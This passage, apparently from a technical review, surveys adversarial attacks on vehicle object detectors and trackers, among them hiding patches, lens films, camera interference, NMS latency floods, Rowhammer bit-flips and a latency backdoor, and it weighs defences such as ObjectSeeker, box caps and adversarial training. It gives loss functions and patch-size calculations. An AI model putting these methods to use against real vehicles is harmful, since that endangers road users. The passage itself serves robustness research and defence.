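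Even this weaker patch could meet the working criterion in the previous section. If 56 per cent of the relevant objects disappeared, recall would be at most 0.44, far below the example limit of 0.8. But an average over unrelated photographs doesn't show whether the same patch would succeed for seven consecutive frames of a drive.

### Hiding one class and sparing the rest

In 2021, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, moved the patch from the scene to the camera lens. Theirs is a transparent film with eight blurred, coloured ovals, designed to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 while leaving other objects visible. The loss has four parts:

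$$\ell = w_1\,\ell_{\text{target}} + w_2\,\ell_{\text{IoU}} + w_3\,\ell_{\text{others}} + w_4\,\ell_{\text{print}}$$

The first part multiplies a candidate's objectness by its "stop sign" probability. Zolfi and colleagues found that neither score alone gave adequate results. The second part is the overlap between the predicted and the true box. The third averages how far the confidence for every other class moves from its value on the clean image, which makes the attack selective. The fourth penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

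They tested the printed film on a webcam pointed at a computer screen playing driving videos. The table shows the share of objects that disappeared, compared with the same test without a film.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs lost | Other objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

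The optimised film was fairly selective. It made the detector lose hardly more of the other objects than random ovals did, but it failed to hide more than half of the stop signs. The plain films are far more effective for denial of service. They need no optimisation or knowledge of the detector, and Zolfi and colleagues compare their effect to blocking the lens. An attacker has to reach the camera to apply any of these films, and could then cover it with tape instead.

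The optimised film partly transferred to detectors not used in its design. In digital tests, average precision for stop signs fell from 81.54 to 57.36 per cent on YOLOv2 and from 94.31 to 54.53 per cent on Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. In most of the filmed scenes, the detector reported the stop sign only very late, which leaves the car little time to respond.

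### Newer attacks and newer detectors

Recent work casts doubt on some of the older success figures. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch drives mAP almost to zero although the detector has not completely missed anyone. The patch breaks one person's box into several fragments or shrinks it to the upper body. Because these boxes each overlap the true box by less than half, the score counts the person as missed and the boxes as false alarms, although a car would probably still brake for a partly detected pedestrian.

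Cao and colleagues count a person as hidden only if no reported box touches them at all. By this measure, a patch they trained on YOLOv5 hid at least one person in an average of 52 per cent of images across seven driving datasets, compared with 45 per cent for T-SEA, an earlier method. An image counts as a success even if the patch hides only one pedestrian in a crowd. This suits a study of pedestrian safety, but it can't show whether a detector has missed most of the objects in view.

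The same study partly explains why patches work less well on the road than in the laboratory. Researchers usually train patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide, in which people are large. Driving images are at least 1,200 pixels wide and pedestrians fill less of the frame, so a patch on a pedestrian has less influence. Cao and colleagues partly compensated by padding the training images, which makes the people smaller relative to the frame.

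Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, train one patch, AdvAD, on two detectors at once to help it transfer to others. The method adjusts each detector's weight during training so that neither dominates. On COCO, replacing a grey patch with AdvAD lowered mAP from 58.89 to 23.61 on YOLOv5 and from 46.95 to 29.27 on Faster R-CNN, the two training detectors. On SSD, the only unseen detector, mAP fell from 56.89 to 32.08. An earlier patch, trained on YOLOv5 alone, had reached 37.47 on SSD, so the second training detector may have helped. But SSD is an old design, and one unseen model is weak evidence for transfer in general.

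Zhu and colleagues also placed AdvAD on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed copies outdoors and indoors. They describe the success rates as high but report no numbers, only example pictures.

Both of these attacks require a patch on each object to be hidden. To hide everything on a street, an attacker would have to attach one to every car and pedestrian, so the results don't show that a single distant patch can disable a current detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents a method that needs only the detector's output scores and chooses the patch's position, size and texture within a limited number of queries. It strongly suppressed detections on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and had a substantial effect on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. A small test with printed and photographed patches also succeeded. An attacker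 would still need a copy of the car's detector that returns scores, because a moving car doesn't provide them.

Skipping non-maximum suppression (NMS), as YOLOv10 does, gives no obvious protection, because this attack lowers the scores before duplicates would be removed. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested YOLOv10 by repeatedly training a patch against the detector and then retraining the detector against the patch. Retraining made the detector more robust, but it still performed worse against patches from later rounds than on clean images.

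### Interfering with the camera

An attacker can also destroy the information before it reaches the detector. Strong light does this by saturating the camera's sensor, because pixels at their maximum value show no contrast. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier demonstrations that a strong light can temporarily blind a camera, but gives no figures for lost detections.

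In their own experiments, Liao and colleagues studied electromagnetic interference. A camera sends its image to the processor row by row, and interference can make some rows go missing. The software then misreads the colours in the affected area, which produces coloured strips across the image. Liao and colleagues simulated these strips by exchanging colour values between neighbouring rows. They compared 300 simulated images with 300 images from real interference and found no significant difference in how badly they affected a range of detectors. This supports the simulation but doesn't prove that the effects are the same.

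Liao and colleagues then applied the strips to 10,000 driving images and tested three vehicle detectors. With 1 to 6 strips, mAP fell by 8 to 22 per cent of its original value, depending on the conditions, and with 13 to 20 strips it fell by 56 to 71 per cent. The drop was largest in motorway scenes, where mAP fell from between 0.74 and 0.78 to between 0.21 and 0.24. They suggest that the models rely on finer details in cluttered city scenes, which makes them less susceptible.

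Even the severe level left some detections intact, but the strips require no knowledge of the network and damaged all three models to a similar degree. A patch optimised for one detector may do much less to another. In the one example Chow and colleagues show, a vanishing pattern made for SSD with a 300-pixel input also removed every detection from the 512-pixel version, but failed against the larger YOLOv3.

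### Size, distance and angle

A patch on the road has to appear large enough in the image for the attack to work. In a small test on eight images, Pavlitskaya and colleagues never exceeded 50 per cent success with patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels in a 416-pixel frame. The success rate was above 90 per cent at 100 × 100 pixels, and larger patches raised it only slightly.

These sizes can be converted into metres. For a camera with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, a patch that should appear $p$ pixels wide at distance $d$ needs a width of

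$$w = \frac{p}{416} \times 2d\,\tan 30^\circ.$$

| Distance from the camera | Width needed for 60 pixels | Width needed for 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.7 m | 2.8 m |
| 20 m | 3.3 m | 5.6 m |
| 50 m | 8.3 m | 13.9 m |

A roadside poster three metres wide reaches 100 pixels only when the camera is within about 11 metres. If the poster's centre is four metres to the side of the camera's path, it leaves the picture at about 7 metres. At 10 metres per second, the car covers those 4 metres in 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames. The braking example in the previous section allowed a blackout of 152 frames at that speed. At 25 metres per second, the poster works for about 5 frames and the allowed blackout is 6. Neither case gives the attacker much time, although a billboard above the road would do better.

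The back of a lorry stays in view for longer, but if it is 2.5 metres wide, it appears only 18 pixels wide to a car 50 metres behind, a two-second gap at 25 metres per second. In slow traffic, with the car 9 metres behind, it would appear 100 pixels wide. These figures are only a rough guide, because a camera with a narrower field of view would enlarge the patch.

Viewing angle also limits these attacks. Lee and Kolter trained for tilts of up to 5 degrees and in-plane rotations of up to 10 degrees, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained for rotations of up to 15 degrees. A driver often sees a roadside sign at a steeper angle than these just before passing it, when it looks largest. Neither study reports how success changes with angle.

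### What a defence can guarantee

Many defences stop working once an attacker takes them into account. Saha and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise images containing their patches, and it was 98 per cent accurate. When they trained new patches to fool both this network and the detector, the network's accuracy on attacked images fell to 5.5 per cent. The new patches still reduced the detector's mAP to 57.66, almost as low as the original patches had.

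A certified defence avoids this cycle by proving that no patch within stated limits can succeed. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this by covering parts of the image. The software divides the image along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, one line at a time, and blanks out each side in turn, which gives 120 partly covered copies. An ordinary detector runs on every copy and on the original, and a final step merges the boxes. Some copies will hide the whole patch while leaving most of an object visible, and the attacker has no influence on those copies, whatever the patch looks like.

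The proof applies to one labelled object at a time. A test program checks, for every permitted patch position, whether at least one copy without the patch produces a box good enough to survive the merging. If one always does, the defence will always report a box of the right class that overlaps the object, even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. In the main tests any overlap counts, so the guaranteed box may cover only a corner of a car.

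Xiang and colleagues could certify 58.9 per cent of the objects in VOC against a single square patch covering 1 per cent of the image when the patch was far from the object, 46.7 per cent when it was close, and 18.0 per cent when it lay on top. For COCO, the figures were 41.5, 28.8 and 15.5 per cent. Both sets of results are for one of the two detectors they tested, set to find 80 per cent of the objects in clean VOC images and 60 per cent in clean COCO images. Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point.

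The defence is therefore strongest against a distant patch, the kind a scene-wide attack would use. Larger patches barely change the result for distant objects, at least up to 10 per cent of the image. But a guaranteed recall of 0.589 is below the example limit of 0.8, so the proof doesn't rule out incapacitation. The figures are minimums, so a real patch might hide fewer objects.

The defence's main drawback is computation, because it runs the detector 120 extra times per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds using eight graphics processors and other optimisations, but this still misses a 33-millisecond deadline. They suggest running the defence on only some frames. Other defences, such as ADAV, compare successive frames instead.

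The main guarantee also assumes a single patch. Xiang and colleagues extended the method to two smaller patches by combining pairs of masks. In a test on 200 images, they certified 51.7 per cent of objects far from both patches but only 5.1 per cent of those under a patch. The proof doesn't cover interference with the camera, which can put coloured strips across the full width of the picture at up to 20 different heights. Covering half of the image may not remove them all.

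## How does a flood of false objects overwhelm a detector?

A flood of false positives can harm a car in two ways. If the false objects reach the planner, it has to find a path around obstacles that don't exist. The flood can also delay the whole object list, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) has to compare each extra candidate box with many others before selecting which to keep. One attack can do both, but a software limit that prevents one harm may not prevent the other.

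### How phantoms push out a real car

Detection software usually limits how many boxes it reports. Gu and colleagues note in their latency survey that the default limit is 300 in the code from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and several of its successors. That code runs NMS on the candidates in order of score, then keeps the 300 highest-scoring boxes that remain.

Suppose an image contains one car, which the network scores at 0.70, and an attack adds 300 phantoms that score 0.80 or more. If no two boxes overlap, NMS keeps all 301. The car ranks last, so the 300-detection limit removes it. The planner receives 300 false objects and no real one. The flood has suppressed the car, and recall falls from 1 to 0 even though the car's score is still 0.70. The phantoms can fit without overlapping, since 300 boxes of 20 × 20 pixels cover 29 per cent of a 640 × 640 image. A detector without NMS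 could lose the car in the same way if, like YOLO26, it outputs at most 300 detections.

If the phantoms scored only 0.30, the car would rank first and the limit would remove a phantom instead. Some of the attacks below raise scores just past the confidence threshold of 0.25, so they would rarely push out a confident detection this way. They still make the detector miss real objects, probably because the pattern that creates the phantoms also disturbs the network's response to the rest of the image.

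### What the extra boxes cost

In the worst case no boxes overlap, so greedy NMS deletes nothing and has to compare every box with all those ranked below it. With $n$ candidates, the first round takes $n-1$ comparisons, the next takes $n-2$, and so on:

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of candidates therefore roughly quadruples the work. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) calls the growth factorial, but the comparisons in each round are added together rather than multiplied. Ten boxes need 45 comparisons, while ten factorial is more than 3.6 million.

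The network's design limits $n$. YOLOv5 predicts three boxes per grid cell, which gives 25,200 candidates for a 640 × 640 image and a worst case of 318 million comparisons. YOLOv8 predicts one box per cell, so it has a third as many candidates (8,400) and about a ninth as many comparisons in the worst case (35 million).

In the textbook procedure, overlap makes NMS much cheaper, because one box could delete all the others in the first round. Software for graphics processors often gives up this saving. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, analyse a common implementation that first computes the overlap of every pair and prunes afterwards. From timings on synthetic boxes, they model the running time as

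$$T = s\,(n^2 + mn)$$

where $n$ boxes enter NMS, $m$ boxes leave it, and $s$ is a constant that depends on the hardware. If NMS keeps everything, $m = n$ and the time is $2sn^2$. If it keeps a single box, the time is about $sn^2$. Preventing overlaps can therefore gain an attacker a factor of two at most, whereas adding candidates raised the time by up to 20 times in the same tests.

Chen and colleagues also checked this on attacked images by varying the overlap threshold. The median image kept 550 boxes and took 200 milliseconds at the strictest setting, and kept all 24,381 boxes and took 245 milliseconds at the loosest.

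The formula fails for small numbers of candidates, where fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes. Processors also do many comparisons at once. In an experiment described below, 188 times as many candidates meant about 35,700 times as many worst-case comparisons, but NMS took only 18 times as long. Measuring the running time is therefore better than inferring it from the number of boxes or comparisons.

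### The first three attacks

Daedalus, published in 2021, floods the detector's output to make it wrong, and any delay is a side effect. Its objective is to raise the candidates' confidence, shrink their boxes, and reduce the overlap between them, so that NMS finds few duplicates and keeps most of the false boxes. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Daedalus produced about 1,500 candidates per image and reduced mAP to below 0.001. It needs a separate pattern for each image, and computing ten of them took 145 minutes. According to Gu and colleagues, its developers also demonstrated it with printed posters.

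Shapira and colleagues made delay the goal. Their attack, Phantom Sponges, is a universal perturbation. For each candidate that still falls short of the confidence threshold $T_{\text{conf}}$, the loss includes the shortfall

$$\ell(c) = T_{\text{conf}} - c_{\text{obj}} \cdot c_{\text{class}}$$

where $c_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness score and $c_{\text{class}}$ is the probability of the chosen class, in this case "car". A candidate drops out of this sum once it passes the threshold, which is why the phantoms tend to have low scores. The full objective is

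$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{objects}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, $x$ is a training image, and the weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. The second term shrinks the boxes, and the third preserves real detections. To compute the third term, the attacker takes each box the detector reports on the clean image, finds the box in the attacked output that overlaps it most, and adds 1 − IoU to the loss. A car adds 0 if its box is unchanged and 1 if no box overlaps it.

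Shapira and colleagues trained the pattern on 1,500 images from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a collection of driving scenes, and tested it on another 500. These are the averages for the small version of YOLOv5, known as YOLOv5s:

| Input | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Weaker pattern, with the preserving term | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
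| Stronger pattern, without it | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

With the preserving term, the phantoms gathered at the sides of the image, where real objects are rare. On driving videos, the stronger pattern raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, cutting the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. Each frame took about 2.5 times as long, an increase of about 150 per cent, though Shapira and colleagues call it a 251 per cent increase.

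In their transfer test, the strong pattern for YOLOv5s made YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 miss most objects but did not slow them, which Shapira and colleagues count as a failure. Only 10 and 5 candidates per image reached NMS in YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 respectively, and the detectors found just 10 and 5 per cent of the original objects. Some of this effect may be due to plain noise. Spread evenly over a 640 × 640 colour image, the pattern's budget would allow a change of about 16 levels out of 255 per colour value, twice the limit in *TrackFlood*, and random patterns also reduced NMS time. When Shapira and colleagues trained one pattern on all three detectors, it flooded each of them with between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates.

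Overload, the attack by Chen and colleagues, drops the terms for overlap and box size, since their formula shows how little these add. It maximises only

$$\sum_i F(\text{confidence}_i)$$

for a function $F$ that rises steeply at low scores and levels off at high ones. The shape matters. With a function that grows ever steeper near 1, the optimisation spent its effort on candidates that had already passed the threshold, and the median image had about 11,000 candidates instead of nearly 20,000. Overload also divides the image into a grid and strengthens the changes in cells that hold few objects. Without the overlap calculations, attacking a batch of 16 images took about three minutes.

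Chen and colleagues tested it on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The median time for YOLOv5s rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, with about 24,000 of the 25,200 possible candidates entering NMS. In a test that ran 1,000 images in sequence, the average time rose as follows:

| Processor | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| GTX 1080 Ti, an older desktop card | 11 ms | 62 ms |
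| A10, a data-centre card | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| A100, a faster data-centre card | 16 ms | 54 ms |

All four miss a 33-millisecond deadline under attack, but only the Jetson slows tenfold. The conditions also favour the attacker, who knows the network completely and computes a new pattern for every image. The patterns did not transfer even between different sizes of YOLOv5.

In *Steal Now, Attack Later*, Gu and colleagues try to remove the need for such knowledge. In their method, the attacker first collects reusable adversarial components and later assembles them into false objects. This worked on several common detectors and on Google's commercial image-recognition service, for less than a dollar per image. The paper reports no timings on a deployment device, so it shows that an outsider can create false objects but not that those objects cause delay.

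### Bigger floods and newer detectors

Later work has mostly refined Phantom Sponges. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, replaced the box-size term with the average overlap between all pairs of boxes. This targets overlap directly, but it needs so much memory that they had to use the old term for some images.

The reported increase of up to 550 per cent in NMS time on YOLOv5s appears to be a rise from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds. Total detection time in that run rose from 9.5 to 14.2 milliseconds. The original attack had no effect with the same settings, but with different weights it raised NMS time to 7.5 milliseconds and total time to 16.4. The new term may therefore do more to preserve real detections than to slow the detector, since 54 per cent of real detections survived with it and 40 per cent survived the original attack with different weights.

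The same study also found that these patterns are fragile. Randomly shrinking the height of the attacked image by 5 to 20 per cent reduced the number of candidates from 11,109 to 907 and raised the share of original objects found from 54 to 75 per cent. An attacker could probably recover some of the effect by training the pattern at many heights.

Groundswell, an attack presented by Xia, Gao and Shi in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, preserves real objects more simply. In the BDD images, the middle 30 per cent of the picture contains over 71 per cent of the objects, because the sky is above and the road surface below. The attack leaves a horizontal band across the middle untouched and adds false objects above and below it. During training, the band widens or narrows until it contains a chosen share of the real objects. Because this method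 avoids comparing boxes pair by pair, its optimisation was about 80 per cent faster than that of earlier methods.

Xia and colleagues also ran three older attacks on the same desktop graphics card, an RTX 3090, so their results are the most useful comparison available. The times are for the whole detector.

| Attack | YOLOv5s | Original objects found by YOLOv5s | YOLOv8s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
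| None | 15.2 ms | 100% | 12.8 ms | 15.3 ms |
| Groundswell, most aggressive | 41.4 ms | 18.1% | 18.2 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Groundswell, most cautious | 24.0 ms | 64.3% | 14.2 ms | 18.7 ms |
| Phantom Sponges, no preserving term | 39.8 ms | 18% | 18.8 ms | 20.3 ms |
| Overload | 31.0 ms | 4.5% | 18.3 ms | 20.1 ms |
| DetStorm | 41.1 ms | 2.2% | 16.8 ms | 20.8 ms |

In its most aggressive form, Groundswell raised the number of candidates on YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000. Xia and colleagues report that candidates increased more than 300-fold and time increased by about 250 per cent, but their figures work out to 188-fold and 172 per cent.

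On this card, YOLOv5s took 29.3 milliseconds in one run with 15,500 candidates and 38.4 with 17,300, so it starts to miss a 33-millisecond deadline somewhere between those counts. YOLOv8s produces at most 8,400 candidates at this resolution, so no flood of this kind could slow it enough to miss the deadline. The newer detectors stay within the deadline under every attack in the table.

These floods threaten the accuracy of YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s more than their speed. Even the cautious form of Groundswell leaves only 64.3 per cent of the original objects detected, which is below the working criterion's example limit of 0.8 for recall. The two measures differ slightly, because Xia and colleagues count every object detected in the clean image, including those that don't matter to the car. The untouched band was supposed to contain 80 per cent of the objects, but the detector probably lost some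 of them because its receptive fields reach far beyond the band.

### Projected patterns and flipped bits

All the times above come from digitally edited images. DetStorm, by Muller and colleagues, uses projected patterns instead, partly because earlier attacks needed either access to the image data or large, conspicuous patches. Gu and colleagues report that DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506 per cent and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

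The 8.1-second figure is hard to reconcile with the 41.1 milliseconds that Xia and colleagues measured for DetStorm. The first is a maximum for a camera perception system and the second is an average for a detector on a fast desktop card, but these differences don't obviously account for a nearly 200-fold gap. A sixfold rise in detected objects is also small compared with the digital floods. Gu and colleagues warn that the projection and the timing in such studies may not come from a single experiment on the road, so 8.1 seconds is best treated as an extreme case, not as what a driver would experience.

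Groundswell has no physical test yet. Xia and colleagues propose a sticker on the lens or a projector, but evaluated the pattern only digitally.

An attacker can also cause the delay without changing the image. Sistla (2025), in *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, alters parameters that affect NMS by using Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips where repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. With 31 flipped bits, the delay rose by up to 71.6 milliseconds, reported as a factor of 20.4. This implies a normal time of only about 3.5 milliseconds, so the increase is again large relative to a short starting time.

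Sistla chooses the bits so that the detections stay intact. The change would also affect every later frame until someone restores the parameters, and nothing in the image would look suspicious. But the attacker needs access to the car's computer or software running on it. Tampering with the training data can have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor that prolongs NMS only when a chosen trigger appears in the image.

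### Do the delays survive realistic tests?

*Latency NMS Attacks*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, is the most thorough challenge to this work. It introduces EVADE, a framework for testing whether attacks work under realistic conditions, and concludes that current NMS latency attacks are "just fantasy".

According to Gu and colleagues, EVADE covered the four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Beyond PhantomSponges and Overload. The tests used seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three datasets and three export formats, and included versions of the models with reduced numerical precision. The researchers generated 114 attacked datasets.

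The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or between sizes of the same version, so an attacker must know exactly which model the car runs. Chen and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues had similar results on a smaller scale. The universal patterns also failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another. This limits their practical use, because an attacker can't choose which streets the car will drive through. The attacks still worked after a change of file format, and Overload also worked at reduced precision.

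EVADE also tested whether any flood could cause a serious delay. It timed NMS on each platform with increasing numbers of synthetic boxes and compared the results with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds for the tasks that depend on detection. On a graphics processor, reaching these limits would have taken more boxes than the models can produce. On an ordinary processor, NMS could take two seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed below 500 milliseconds for YOLOv8. Newer models are again safer because they pass fewer candidates to NMS.

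This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of deadline. A detector that takes 77 milliseconds per frame meets a 100-millisecond deadline, but it processes only 13 frames per second and can't keep up with a camera that delivers 30.

The measurements also conflict. Chen and colleagues recorded a median of 217.8 milliseconds on the Jetson NX, well above EVADE's lower limit. Perhaps the two studies ran NMS differently, or none of EVADE's platforms was as slow as the Jetson NX. Gu and colleagues complain that the original evaluations didn't state decisive settings, including the image size, confidence threshold and version of NMS. This is somewhat unfair to Shapira and colleagues, who give both thresholds and compare two versions of NMS, but across the literature, readers often can't tell whether two delays are comparable.

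### Limits before and after NMS

EVADE also tested three defences, and *Latency NMS Attacks* describes all of them as successful. One lowered the limit on reported boxes from 300 to 10. In the figures Gu and colleagues quote, the average number of boxes under the four attacks fell from 152–300 to 6–8, compared with 5 on clean images.

Gu and colleagues object that this number doesn't measure the work. The Ultralytics software processes an image in this order:

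1. It discards candidates below the confidence threshold.
2. It sorts the rest and keeps at most 30,000.
3. It runs NMS on everything that remains.
4. It keeps at most 300 of the survivors.

The defence changed only step 4. With 19,000 candidates, NMS still has to make up to 180 million comparisons, whether the software then reports 300 boxes or 10. The new count was bound to be low because the software can report at most 10 boxes, so it isn't evidence that the detector became faster.

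Gu and colleagues call the limit in step 4 an emission cap, since it applies to the items leaving a stage. An admission cap, like the one in step 2, applies to the items entering a stage, so it limits the work the stage does. The step 2 cap of 30,000 has no effect in practice, because YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 cannot produce that many candidates at the usual image size. Lowering it to 1,000 would reduce the worst case from 180 million comparisons to about 500,000. It would still leave room for ordinary traffic, since the clean images in Xia and colleagues' test averaged 101 candidates.

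The common implementation of NMS finds all the boxes before discarding those over the emission cap, so the cap doesn't save the time it could if NMS stopped once it had found enough. The cap still limits how many false objects the tracker and planner receive in each frame.

Either kind of cap can discard real objects. EVADE's limit of 10 matches the largest number of objects in any image in its COCO test, but a busy junction can contain more. Caps also keep the highest-scoring detections, so phantoms that outscore a real object can displace it, as in the example of the 300 phantoms. Against Phantom Sponges, whose phantoms mostly score just above the threshold, an admission cap should retain a clearly visible car. An attacker who knows about the cap could instead optimize for fewer phantoms with higher scores, giving up the delay to hide the car.

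A time limit has a similar weakness. The Ultralytics code can abandon the remaining images in a batch when processing takes too long, which stops the delay but leaves those images without detections. Shapira and colleagues point out that interrupting the detector every few frames achieves the attacker's goal.

The other two defences in EVADE alter the image before detection. A purifier based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reduced the count on one YOLOv8 model to the clean level of 5 for all four attacks. JPEG compression did nearly as well, although 55 boxes remained under Overload, and 64 under Daedalus on a newer YOLO model. These results also count boxes after NMS, but they are more convincing because removing the pattern before detection probably reduces the number of candidates too. Neither test involved an attacker who had prepared for the defence. In a different system,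 which sends difficult images from a device to the cloud, such attackers defeated all twelve simple image transformations tested, including JPEG compression.

The objection by Gu and colleagues therefore undermines one of EVADE's three defences but doesn't affect its transfer results. Gu and colleagues also accept that the hardware timings are relevant to how long NMS takes, though these timings come from synthetic boxes rather than from the attacks. Someone who doesn't know exactly which detection model a car runs, and can't record images similar to those its camera will capture, has little chance of delaying it with any of the four published attacks. The risk is greater for a car that runs a publicly available YOLOv5 model on a small embedded computer.

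### Training the detector to ignore phantoms

Capping the number of boxes leaves the network as easy to fool as before. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead retrain the network with Underload, an adversarial training method. They attack the network repeatedly during training and teach it the right answer for each attacked image.

The training does not need to copy each published attack. Wang and colleagues compared the network's outputs under a pattern that maximised Overload's objective and one that maximised the detector's own objectness loss. The outputs were very similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.875 and 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They also found that phantoms appear in the background first, because turning a patch of empty road into a "car" takes a smaller change than adding a second object on top of a real one. Underload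 therefore concentrates its training attacks on the background.

The training stops when the flood is small enough for the hardware. Let $S$ be the speed at which the processor computes overlaps, $W$ the bandwidth between the graphics processor and the main processor, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measured constants. A frame with $n$ candidates meets the deadline $T$ if

$$\frac{\alpha n^2}{S} + \frac{\beta n}{W} < T - T_{\text{network}}$$

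where $T_{\text{network}}$ is the time for the neural network itself. Solving for $n$ gives the largest flood the hardware can handle:

$$n < \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{W^2} + \frac{4\alpha\,(T - T_{\text{network}})}{S}} - \frac{\beta}{W}\right)$$

The published version of this formula has a minus sign under the root and omits the last term. This looks like a mistake, because the permitted number of boxes would then decrease as the deadline got longer.

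The two terms on the left of the first inequality explain why a faster graphics card doesn't remove the problem. On small devices, the overlap calculations take most of the time. On desktop cards, moving data between the two processors becomes the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues report that the strongest attacks exceeded 33 milliseconds even on an A100, and Chen and colleagues found the same.

Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 per second on a Jetson Orin NX, a newer computer in the same family as the one Chen and colleagues used in their tests. Its effect on accuracy depends on the images. The table shows the mAP of YOLOv5s, in per cent, on two datasets: VOC, which contains everyday photographs, and BDD, which contains driving scenes.

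| Images and training | Clean | Under Phantom Sponges | Under Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard training | 73.3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| VOC, Underload | 68.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 |
| BDD, standard training | 50.7 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| BDD, Underload | 34.6 | 25.1 | 26.5 |

The defence reduces clean accuracy only a little on everyday photographs, but by about a third on driving scenes. That loss applies on every journey, even if no attack ever occurs. Wang and colleagues note that the road users in BDD are small and leave a lot of background open to attack. Two other methods of adversarial training did slightly worse on the same data.

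In images of the patterns, false objects appear first in the padding that the software adds around a resized picture. A projector or poster can't alter this area, so digital tests that allow changes there overstate what a physical attack could do.

Removing NMS would avoid its quadratic running time. In a supplement to the Underload paper, Wang (2025) tiled copies of single-object pictures into increasingly large grids and timed two detectors that don't use NMS, DETR and RT-DETR. Their running time hardly changed with the number of objects. However, these detectors still pass their boxes to the tracker, which the SlowTrack and TrackFlood attacks overload.

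## What happens when the flood reaches the object tracker?

The tracker's workload grows with the number of boxes it receives, even when the detector skips non-maximum suppression (NMS). The tracker also keeps a record of objects after the detector loses them, which protects the car from brief detection failures but lets false objects accumulate from frame to frame.

### The tracker's work in one frame

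Suppose the tracker holds $M$ tracks when $N$ new detections arrive. It forecasts where each track's box should now be, then compares every forecast with every detection, usually by intersection over union (IoU), to find the best set of pairs. It then updates the matched tracks. Each unmatched detection starts a provisional track, which the tracker confirms only after $H$ consecutive frames with a detection. An unmatched track counts as lost, and the tracker deletes it after $R$ consecutive frames without a match. Both $H$ and $R$ are tracker settings.

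*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) cites recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. It adds that deployed systems usually use smaller values.

Matching takes the most computation. The table of overlaps has $M \times N$ entries, and choosing the best pairs from it can take up to the order of $\max(M,N)^3$ operations, according to the latency survey by Gu and colleagues. Going from 20 tracks and 20 detections to 200 of each raises the number of comparisons from 400 to 40,000, and the upper limit on the operations needed to choose the pairs rises a thousandfold. Some trackers pair boxes greedily, which avoids the cubic step but still requires the comparisons.

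### Errors that the tracker absorbs

A phantom that lasts for fewer than $H$ frames never becomes a confirmed track. A real car that the detector misses for a second stays on the tracker's list at its forecast position. Jia and colleagues therefore argued that an attack on the detector alone would need a success rate of over 98 per cent to affect tracking, a rate that no existing attack had reached.

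The 98 per cent figure is 59 frames out of 60, so it applies only to $R = 60$, and even then it is a rough guide. If the attack succeeded independently on each frame at that rate, it would succeed on all 60 frames of a given run only 36 per cent of the time. With $R = 5$, which Jia and colleagues also tested, a 90 per cent success rate per frame would give a full run of five 59 per cent of the time.

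The forecast also gets worse the longer it runs. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a forecast that assumes constant speed is off by 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two.

An object that has no track yet gets no protection at all, and the confirmation rule actually helps the attacker. If the detector finds a new pedestrian in each frame with probability $q$, independently of the other frames, the average wait for $H$ detections in a row is

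$$\frac{1-q^H}{(1-q)\,q^H}$$

frames. With $H = 6$, this is about 7 frames for a detector that finds the pedestrian 95 per cent of the time. If an attack lowers that to 50 per cent, the wait rises to 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds. At 72 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example could afford to lose only 37 frames. Hiding a new object half of the time may therefore be enough, whereas removing an established one takes near-perfect suppression.

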